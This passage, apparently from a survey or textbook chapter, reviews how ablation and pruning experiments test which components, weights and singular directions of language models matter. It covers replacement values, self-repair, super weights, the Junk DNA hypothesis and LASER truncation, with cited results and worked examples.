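The effect of removing a component depends on whether it is replaced with zero (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation) or its value on another random input (resample ablation). For example, if one of the large coordinates has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, zero ablation changes it by a mean square of 0.26, mean ablation by 0.01 and resample ablation by 0.02. If the coordinate mostly acts as a constant, it will look important under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. If the experiment's arms are matched by squared size, it is therefore best to use the squared size of the change the ablation makes.

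Setting a neuron to zero can add a misleading signal instead of removing one, because zero is not always a neutral value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied neurons that help language models judge whether a statement is true. Suppose such a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one, so that the neutral value is 2.5. Zero is on the "false" side, five times as far from neutral as 2 is. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement therefore inserts a strong signal for the wrong answer. Mean ablation was close to neutral on average in the models studied, but not for every pair of statements.

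In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from removing a component. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, and only this damage shows what the component was for. Spoofing happens when the replacement value misleads later layers, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

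To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage, found by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a draw from a set of constants, and its average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

The comparison of methods used GPT-2 small and a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should predict the recipient, "Mary".

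| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

The counterfactual method replaces the component's value with its value from a nearly identical sentence with different names. This usually causes little disruption of its own, but someone has to design suitable sentence pairs for every task. Optimal ablation doesn't need these pairs, and its ranking of components was the most similar to the counterfactual one. For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

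The choice of replacement values also affects how sparse a task appears. Li and Janson searched for sets of 1,000 connections that could do the task with all other connections ablated. With optimal ablation, the best set had 32% less error than with counterfactual replacement, 62% less than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resampling. A task can therefore look dense because the replacement values disrupt the network, even if a small set of connections holds most of the information.

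Optimal ablation is also biased, because it gives the lowest available estimate of damage. This makes it a strict test of whether a component is necessary. It is a lenient test of whether a component is sufficient, because it replaces all the other components with constants trained to help with the task.

### Damage from unfamiliar activations

Even replacing a component's value with one it often takes can produce an activation vector that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal activations for some class lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and include the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

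An altered vector with an unusual part can be harmless if later layers ignore that part, but it is misleading if the part activates a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use. Checking how far the altered vector lies from normal ones doesn't reliably separate the two cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions got the expected answer only through those pathways. They then tried to detect these interventions by their distance from normal activations. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns and never exceeded 0.62 on the other task. The misleading interventions were often closer to normal activations than the valid ones were.

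It is less clear how often this happens in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, an open family of research models, Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one method that optimises its interventions. Their detector worked poorly when every neuron stayed within its normal range, so these figures may be too low.

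Unfamiliar activations are a particular problem when comparing large components with small ones. In the example, removing the ten large coordinates moves the vector by 1.58, almost its whole length of 1.61, while removing the 990 small ones moves it by only 0.31. Some of the extra damage from removing large components may come from this larger displacement. A useful control is to shift the vector by the same distance in random directions and measure the damage.

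### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also hide the damage from a removal, which is called self-repair. In the indirect object task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small help write the correct name. The model's margin is its score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one, measured in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The intact model uses the three heads, although they are not strictly necessary.

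Gong and colleagues found the backups by measuring every head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads. When they ranked the heads by how much their effect grew, a known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. As a control, they removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because they did similar damage at a similar depth. Ranking by growth then placed a known backup above another head only 40% of the time, so the backups were responding to the loss of the three main heads and not to damage in general.

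"Repair" may be a misleading word for some of this. Ahmad and colleagues found that 52 of 81 downstream directions already opposed the true-or-false signal in the intact model, roughly in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removed the opposition. Suppose a later layer in the example subtracts 60% of whatever the ten large coordinates contribute. They contribute 5, so the layer subtracts 3 and the output is 11.9. Removing the ten coordinates also removes that subtraction, so the output falls by only 2, to 9.9. This makes the large coordinates look less important than their direct contribution would suggest.

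In ordinary runs, adjacent layers often write partly opposing vectors. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between adjacent layers. Layers further apart mostly did not oppose each other.

Normalisation can also compensate for the removal. Removing the ten large coordinates shrinks the vector in the example to about a fifth of its length. A step that restores the usual length would multiply the remaining small coordinates by about 5, raising their contribution to the output from 9.9 to around 50. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the scaling factor at its value from the intact run.

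The amount of compensation depends on the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads from six Pythia models on the same name task. The ten highest-ranked heads contributed different amounts in each model, so they compared the models at an equal direct loss of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a loss of about 0.38 logits remained. An ablation that looks harmless in a small model may therefore do damage in a larger one, at least on this task.

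After removing a component, a researcher can freeze later components at their original values to measure its direct contribution, or let them respond to measure what the network loses overall. A paper should report which one it measured. Retraining before the measurement gives the network more opportunity to compensate. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) makes the related point that removing a part after training is not equivalent to training a network without it.

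### Removing components in many combinations

Because of these interactions, the sum of single-removal effects can overestimate the joint effect as well as underestimate it. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that can run some of its layers a second time. Removing the repeats of three adjacent layers one at a time raised the loss by a total of 0.02465 nats, but removing all three together raised it by 0.00807. For layers spaced further apart, the joint effect was within 4% of the sum. Removing more components can even do less harm than removing fewer. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the margin on the name task by less than ablating the 26 heads known to perform it.

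Testing components as one large group can still miss important ones. If two components cancel each other, removing them together would make both look unimportant, even though removing either one alone harms performance. SAE features can also cancel in this way.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) uses a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. For every token, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. The model's output should then stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is fully or partly removed. Testing every combination isn't feasible, so training uses random combinations along with adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible.

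The team at Goodfire, an AI company, applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. After the text "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. The researchers searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. The first search removed all other pieces completely. The second also required the result to survive random and adversarial removals.

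| Which pieces stay fully on | Others all removed | Others removed in random combinations | Others removed in adversarial combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces, from the simple search | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces, from the stricter search | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Six pieces are enough to produce the prediction under the usual test of sufficiency. But those six don't suppress the pathways that favour other words, so the prediction fails when the optimiser switches a particular combination of other pieces back on. Switching on random combinations didn't reveal this failure. Under the stricter test, the prediction seems to need 150 pieces rather than six.

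Both sets also give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign that they may not be reproducing what the model does. A small set can outperform the model by leaving out components that hurt its accuracy. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts are Greater Than Sums*, found such components by reading predictions directly from individual attention heads and MLPs in Meta's Llama-2-7B on eight classification tasks. The best single component for each task, picked with hindsight, beat the full model by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The worst did 17.2 points worse than guessing, so it consistently pushed towards wrong answers.

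An adversarial test can also be too strict. In the earlier example, the 990 small coordinates have random signs, so about 495 are positive and 495 negative. Removing all of them changes the output by about 0.3, and removing a random half typically changes it by less. But an optimiser could remove only the positive ones, which would lower the output by about 5 and cancel the contribution of the ten large coordinates. The test would then count hundreds of small coordinates as important because of a combination that would almost never arise by chance.

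Braun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and haven't settled how much robustness to demand. Their decomposition has limited robustness. After 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. The figure of 150 therefore depends partly on how long the adversarial optimisation runs. It also measures only how many pieces the prediction needs, because the team didn't select them by size.

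Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared the importance of units with their size in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. Their network predicted the features of animals, and one layer represented which type of feature to predict. The network was small enough for them to test every combination of kept and removed units in that layer. They gave more weight to the combinations that performed well, and counted a unit as important if those combinations nearly always kept it or nearly always removed it. A unit's importance correlated with its activation at 0.66, so size was a useful guide, but many highly active units had low importance.

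### A checklist for published claims

A claim that a task depends on large components, or on small ones, is more convincing if the paper meets these conditions:

- It defines the components and states how it measured their size.
- It removes the small components together as well as one at a time.
- It tests the large components alone, as well as testing the model without them.
- It includes many random removals, matched by count and by squared size.
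- It shows the full curve, using a score that registers partial damage.
- It gets the same answer with more than one replacement value.
- It states whether later layers could respond, and whether anyone retrained the model before measuring the damage.
- Any set it calls sufficient reproduces the full model's output, including its mistakes, and still does so when other components are removed in varied combinations.

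## Testing individual weights by pruning

A magnitude pruning experiment removes the smallest weights, keeps the largest, and measures how much task performance remains, so it covers two of the four arms described earlier. Researchers mostly prune so that models take less compute to run, and they seldom run the other two arms, which remove the largest weights or a random set.

### Magnitude pruning and its early success

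Magnitude pruning works as follows:

1. Choose a sparsity, which is the fraction of weights to remove, such as 50%.
2. Sort the weights by absolute value and find the value that half of them fall below.
3. Set every weight below that threshold to zero.
4. Measure the loss or the task score.
5. Optionally, retrain the remaining weights while holding the removed ones at zero, then prune again.

At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning changes a row of weights from 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 to 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.6. A single threshold for the whole network can remove every weight in a layer whose weights are all small, so researchers often set a separate threshold for each matrix.

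In 2015, Song Han and colleagues alternated pruning and retraining on two image classifiers. This cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to about 10 million, with no loss of accuracy. Each network could therefore do without around 90% of its weights, provided that the rest were retrained.

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. They trained a small image classifier, pruned its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained the smaller network. Networks with 10% to 20% of the original weights could match the accuracy of the full network. These smaller networks did worse if their weights started from new random values, so the "winning ticket" was a set of connections together with their starting values.

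Both results depend on retraining, which lets the remaining weights compensate for the removed ones. They show that a small network can do the task, but the original network may have used many more weights. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually prune these models in one step and test them immediately. This is also a better test of which weights the trained model uses.

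### Where magnitude fails in language models

Without retraining, language models tolerate much less pruning. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarizes a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that one-step magnitude pruning could remove 30% to 50% of the weights in pretrained transformers before performance collapsed. Up to that point, one-step pruning did as well as lottery ticket methods, which need much more computation. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes magnitude pruning as effective for smaller networks but poor for large ones.

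In large language models, some activation dimensions have far larger values than the rest, so a small weight that multiplies one of them can contribute more to the output than a large weight elsewhere. Magnitude pruning removes the small weight first because it ranks weights only by absolute value.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, a method that corrects this. Wanda uses the score described earlier, a weight's magnitude times the norm of its input, but ranks each weight only against others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same fraction of its weights.

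SparseGPT, also from 2023, looks for a sparse matrix $\widehat{W}$ that gives nearly the same outputs as the original matrix $W$ on sample inputs $X$:

$$\min_{\widehat{W}} \; \|WX - \widehat{W}X\|^2 \quad \text{with a fixed number of nonzero weights}$$

One pruning method applies the idea behind Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time. After removing a weight, it adjusts the remaining weights in the layer to compensate. This is feasible because the curvature of the layer's output error depends only on the layer's inputs and is the same for every output. A layer with 512 inputs needs a curvature matrix with about 262,000 entries, far fewer than the full Hessian.

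The two methods perform similarly, but Wanda takes much less computation. Later versions also use gradients. Yang (2025), in *Wanda++*, adds gradients computed within each transformer block and reports perplexity up to 32% lower than Wanda's, with pruning taking under 10 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Wanda is better suited than SparseGPT to finding out which weights a model uses because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged, as the step-by-step version in *Thanos* (2025) shows. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights, so a model that still works after pruning may be relying on those adjustments. Neither method tests the effect of weight size alone. If Wanda preserves a task at a sparsity where magnitude pruning destroys it, the task depends on some of the small weights that Wanda kept.

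### Pruned reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and pruning harms them more than it harms ordinary language models. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to prune small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They varied the calibration data, the sample text that supplies the inputs $X$, and tested the models on 500 mathematics problems.

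| Model and sparsity | Web text | Problems only | Problems and the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, unpruned | 83.2% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 1.5 billion, 20% removed | 82.2% | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| 1.5 billion, 50% removed | 35.6% | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| 7 billion, unpruned | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| 7 billion, 50% removed | 74.4% | 81.2% | 90.0% |

The number of removed weights is the same in each row, so whether a model seems to need more than half its weights for mathematics depends heavily on how the researcher chose which weights to remove and compensated for their removal. SparseGPT uses the calibration data for both steps, so it is hard to tell which step helped.

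Wanda removes weights without adjusting the remaining ones, so changing the calibration data only changes which weights it removes. *OBC-Prune* (2026) used it to remove 40% of the weights from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Accuracy on the same kind of problems fell from 88.6% to 70.2% with web text as calibration data, but only to 86.2% with the paper's selection of reasoning data. The calibration method of Lucas and colleagues did worse than web text, with an accuracy of 63.4%.

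Accuracy can also fall when the model can still reason. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved before pruning. When sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, the share of answers that were finished but wrong rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%, while the share that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. In about 41% of the unfinished attempts at 60% sparsity, the model had reached the correct answer, typically 13% of the way through the text, and then kept going, often in a loop. Making the length limit four times as long helped almost none of them.

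The researchers then added a direction to the activations that steers the model towards finishing. In a 14-billion-parameter model at 60% sparsity, this raised average accuracy from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the unpruned model. Failure to stop therefore causes part of the damage, but this fix recovered only about a ninth of the lost accuracy. The high accuracy on finished answers may also overstate the pruned models' ability, because the problems on which they loop could be the harder ones.

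### One weight that breaks a model

Removing a single weight from a neural network can do more damage than removing half of its weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such a weight in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, and called it a super weight. They compared removing it with removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
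|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 35.1% | 0.5% |
| Super weight removed, its main activation restored | 721 | 50.1% | 12.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, perplexity rises by three orders of magnitude, but the table shows a factor of 214, a little over two orders of magnitude. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so ranking weights by size would not have singled it out.

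The weight is in the third block of the model, in the second MLP matrix, where it connects neuron 7003 to dimension 3968 of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues traced its effect through the network:

1. Neuron 7003 takes an unusually large value. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs is the product of two numbers, which makes such spikes possible.
2. The super weight multiplies this value. Because both factors are large, their product dominates everything else that the layer writes to dimension 3968. The result is a super activation, a case of the massive activations mentioned earlier.
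3. The residual stream carries the super activation through the later layers at the same position and almost the same size, whatever the prompt.
4. In the final output, it helps keep down the probability of common words and punctuation such as "the" and the comma.

Removing the super weight shrinks the super activation by 75%. It also roughly doubles the probability of "the" and raises the probability of a comma about tenfold. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

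To check how much of the damage comes from losing the super activation, the researchers removed the weight but restored the activation. This recovered about 42% of the lost average accuracy. That figure warrants some caution because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, while the last-word score remains very low. Excluding the two matching scores, the recovery is about 31%. Recovery is partial by either measure, so the weight also affects the model in other ways, such as by changing dimension 3968 at other tokens.

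### Super weights in newer models

The mechanism suggests a way to find super weights without testing billions of weights. Yu and colleagues run one prompt and look for a layer where the input and output of the second MLP matrix both spike. The position of the input spike gives the neuron, and the position of the output spike gives the dimension it writes to. They found one to six super weights in each of several models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3 families. Instruction fine-tuning didn't change the positions of the super weights in the models they checked.

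Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removals at known coordinates in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, an open research model, perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000. They also checked whether the locations depend on the input, and found that the same nine positions in OLMo-1B always produced the largest spikes across 1,000 text samples.

They then zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with no measurable effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5 were bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), so size alone doesn't make a weight critical. The test doesn't rule out super weights in the newer models, because the researchers didn't search them for activation spikes.

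Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, ran a spike search on mixture-of-experts models. These models divide each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Every model he tested had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when he removed them. Its three super weights were in the same three experts, out of 6,144, that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical. Wesel suggests that most such models spread work more evenly because training penalises overuse of any one expert, and that Qwen3 applies this penalty more loosely. He did not test this explanation by training models with stricter and looser penalties.

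Wesel also found that some spikes appeared only with the demonstration prompt from the original paper and vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts, so relying on a single prompt can produce false candidates. Super weights exist in several model families, including one from 2025, but they are not universal. These tests covered only models from 2025 or earlier.

### Fragility and stored information

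A super weight can hold very little of what the model knows, because Llama-7B stores each weight as a 16-bit number, which has room for about two letters of plain text. The super activation is also nearly the same for every prompt, so it gives later layers almost no information about the particular question.

A single weight can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. Suppose a network's output is $s \cdot f(x)$, where $f$ uses a million weights to compute the answer and $s$ is a single weight with the value 1. Setting $s$ to zero makes every output zero, even though $f$ still computes the answer.

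Normalisation can make one weight matter in a similar way, because it enlarges the other entries of a vector when a large one shrinks. For example, a vector might have 4,096 entries, one of which is 1,000 while the rest are about 1. Cutting the large entry by 75%, as removing the super weight does, makes every other normalised entry at that token nearly four times larger than later layers normally receive. This can disrupt the whole model even if the large entry carried no information.

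The damaged models keep some of their knowledge. Pruning made OLMo-7B's perplexity 4,400 times higher, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, where guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-MoE also stayed above chance on a broad knowledge test, even though it wrote gibberish in conversation.

Fine-tuning only the largest weights does not work as a way to teach a model new skills, so weights that are hard to remove are evidently not always easy to train. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights by magnitude in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science test fell from 60.7% to about 25%. Fine-tuning 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once.

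Another experiment suggests that the super weight isn't the only reason its matrix is fragile. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) took the matrix in Llama 2 7B that contains the super weight and rebuilt it from its largest singular values, adding more until the original behaviour returned. Recovering the super weight was necessary for recovering the activations, but not sufficient. A matrix without a super weight gave qualitatively the same result.

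The gradient times value score can also identify fragile weights. Datta and colleagues tested three models on programming, mathematics and common-sense questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of the tests. Removing the same number of weights with the most extreme values, or with the most extreme gradients, reduced performance far less. Llama 3.2 3B is one of the models in which zeroing the two largest weights had no effect, so a model without an obvious super weight can still be fragile.

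Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones. The damaged models repeated themselves or made errors in otherwise fluent reasoning. For example, one split $20 among three siblings when the problem had four.

The score predicts the effect of each removal less well. Taken literally, it predicts that the loss will rise after removing weights at one end of the ranking and fall after removing those at the other, but removing either group made the models collapse. The score can therefore find sensitive weights, but a first-order estimate is unreliable for a change this large.

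### The Junk DNA hypothesis

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) make the opposite claim in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, named after stretches of DNA that biologists once dismissed as useless. They propose that small weights also matter because they hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks, but that easy tests don't reveal this. They expect performance to drop sooner on harder tasks as pruning removes these weights.

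Testing this requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on pruning. Yin and colleagues used six such measures. They used RoBERTa (an older language model) for the first and Vicuna (a chat model based on Llama) for the other five.

| What varies | Easy end | Hard end |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of fine-tuning data | All of it | A small sample |
| Options in a multiple-choice question | Two | Four |
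| Text supplied with a trivia question | A short passage containing the answer | None |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Five | None |
| Gap between human and model scores | 17.5% of the human score | 60.4% of the human score |
| Form of the answer | Choose a letter | State a fact |

The human gap, the difference between human and model scores as a percentage of the human score, is a way to compare different tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, people score 95% and Vicuna-13B scores 78.35%, so the gap is 17.5%. The gap is 37.6% on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a situation continues, and 60.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

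The experiments pruned the models by magnitude and measured the fall in performance as a share of the unpruned score. In easy settings, removing the smallest 10% to 15% of weights usually did little harm. With five worked examples in the prompt, Vicuna-7B scored as well on a broad knowledge test after 14% of its weights were removed, but the same pruning lowered its score when the prompt had no examples. On some hard tasks, removing 10% to 20% of weights caused a significant drop. Two other pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, showed the same pattern and helped more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

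Measuring the drop as a share of the original score can distort the comparison, because random guessing gets some answers right. Suppose pruning halves a model's advantage over guessing. With two options, its score might fall from 80% to 65%, a relative drop of 19%. With four options, it might fall from 60% to 42.5%, a relative drop of 29%. Performance on the four-option version looks more fragile, even though the model lost half its advantage over guessing in both cases.

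This can't explain all of the results. Vicuna-13B scores 36.4% on OpenBookQA, where guessing gives 25%, so falling to chance would be a relative drop of 31%, compared with 36% on the easier PIQA. The measure is therefore slightly biased against the hypothesis in that comparison. The trivia questions also have no answer options to guess from.

Another possible explanation is that hard tasks are more sensitive to any kind of damage, not just the removal of small weights. Yin and colleagues compared pruning with quantization, which stores every weight less precisely. The rank correlation between compression and damage was between 0.975 and 1 for pruning at every difficulty level they report. For quantization, it ranged from 0.316 to 0.872 and was higher for the harder versions of both tasks. Pruning did harm more consistently, which is some evidence that removing small weights differs from other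 kinds of damage. But the correlation measures only how steadily harm grows with compression at a given difficulty level, and the comparison did not match the two methods by the size of the error they introduce. Removing random weights with the same total squared size would be a better control.

They also tested whether fine-tuning could repair the loss, using RoBERTa in four versions:

- All weights intact and free to change.
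- All weights intact, but the small ones frozen.
- The small weights removed and held at zero.
- The small weights removed, but free to grow back during fine-tuning.

The two versions that kept the original small weights did better than the two that lost them. Freezing the smallest 90% of the weights did not reduce performance on three easier tasks, and up to 70% could stay frozen on harder ones. Performance depended more on the values those weights already had than on being able to change them. This is the paper's best evidence that small weights contain something useful.

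The "small" weights in that experiment are the smallest 90%, which includes many medium-sized ones. The paper calls the loss irreversible, but it only shows that fine-tuning on one task's data didn't repair RoBERTa. Repeating some of the original training on general text might have repaired it.

The super weight and Junk DNA results are compatible because both concern which weights are necessary. A model can need both one large weight to keep its activations in a workable range and millions of small ones to answer difficult questions.

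### Easy tests, perplexity and retraining

A multiple-choice test can miss severe damage because researchers usually score it by comparing the model's probabilities for the listed answers and ignoring everything else. If a damaged model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.002 and the other three 0.001 each, its answer counts as correct, even though it would almost never write any of those letters. Wesel offers this as the reason Qwen3-MoE scored above chance without its super weights. Asking the model to write its answer would reveal the damage.

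Perplexity reflects that kind of damage but can miss others. It measures how well the model predicts each token of a text that someone else wrote, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested their pruned 7-billion-parameter model in a similar way, by giving it correct solutions from the unpruned version. At 60% sparsity, it still gave the marker that ends the reasoning a probability of 0.92 at the right place. When it wrote its own solutions, it often failed to reach such a place. After one repetitive paragraph, the next was also repetitive 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the unpruned model. At 70% sparsity, the marker's probability at the right place was only 0.04, but this was still well above its probability earlier in the solution, so the model could still recognise the stopping point to some extent.

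Average loss on ordinary text can also hide damage to a rare skill. If one token in a thousand requires arithmetic and pruning adds 2 nats to the loss on each of those tokens, the average rises by 0.002 nats and perplexity by 0.2%. Scoring each task separately would reveal the damage.

Retraining creates the opposite problem. A removed weight can look unnecessary because the model has relearned what it lost. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the remaining weights of their 7-billion-parameter model at 60% sparsity, and its score on programming problems rose from 14.7% to 33.4%. But the training examples came from an unpruned model with twice as many parameters, so some of the improvement may be new knowledge. Training an unpruned copy on the same examples would show how much the examples alone improve the score. A researcher could also leave one skill out of the retraining data. If that skill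 returns along with the others, the remaining weights probably still contained it.

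## Testing the directions inside a weight matrix

Rotating the axes of a matrix changes its individual weights but not its singular values, so some researchers remove directions with small singular values instead of small weights. Their results seem to conflict, since the model answers more questions correctly after the removal in some experiments but loses facts, arithmetic or the benefits of fine-tuning in others.

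### Truncating a matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is the matching output direction and $\sigma_i$ is the singular value. Truncation keeps the pieces with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. Take a matrix with singular values 10 and 0.1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{pmatrix} = 10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

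Deleting the second piece turns every entry into 5. The squared error is 0.01, out of a total squared size of 100.01. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix with only one such piece comes closer to the original.

The truncated matrix can be close to the original and still give a noticeably different output for some inputs. The input (1, 1) gives (10, 10) before and after truncation. The input (20, −18) lies mostly along the second direction, and its output changes from (11.9, 8.1) to (10, 10). Suppose these outputs are the logits for "cup" and "glass", and no other word is plausible. The probability of "cup" then falls from 98% to 50%, although the deleted piece was only 0.01% of the matrix's squared size.

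### Deleting small directions can improve answers

*The Truth Is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) reported that truncating a single matrix in a trained model could make the model more accurate without retraining. The method, called LASER, has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of directions to keep. For each task, the researchers chose the settings with the highest accuracy on 20% of the questions, then tested them on the other 80%. The best edits to GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, often kept only a small fraction of the directions.

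| Task | Layer edited (0 to 27) | Directions kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a fact (CounterFact) | 27 | 1% | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| Judging a claim true or false | 24 | 1% | 50.2% | 56.2% |
| Telling a person's gender from a biography | 14 | 1% | 70.9% | 97.5% |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 26 | 1% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Open questions with longer answers (HotPotQA) | 27 | 10% | 19.6% | 19.5% |

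These results come from the best truncations found in a search, so they show that a helpful truncation often exists, not that small directions are usually harmful. Truncating MLP matrices in GPT-J's early layers made it worse at the fact questions, and truncation began to help only around layer 20. Removing most of the directions in attention matrices had little effect either way. Even the helpful edits made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, a loss increase of about 0.04 nats.

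The gains on fact questions were largest for facts that appear rarely in the training data. To see what the deleted small directions had contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only those directions in the edited matrix. The model answered either with a common word such as "the" or with a wrong answer of the right kind, such as "Portuguese" where the correct answer was "Russian". They suggest that the small directions hold answers that compete with the correct one, and that combining all the directions produces a generic word.

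Zeroing the smallest individual weights in late MLP matrices improved accuracy about as much as removing the smallest singular values. Removing the layer altogether could also be better than keeping the full matrix, though not as good as truncating it. Part of the gain from truncation may therefore come from weakening the layer in any way, and a control that removed random directions would help measure that part.

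### Why "the" becomes less likely

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) traces the gain to what MLPs learn. After the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gives "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. LASER lowers the probability of "the" to 0.027 and raises that of "Spain" to 0.300. "The" was a valid continuation, because the intact model goes on to write "the north of Spain". The intact model also predicts "Spain" directly if the prompt ends with "the country of". It could therefore already produce the fact, and truncation mainly weakened its tendency to write "the" after "in".

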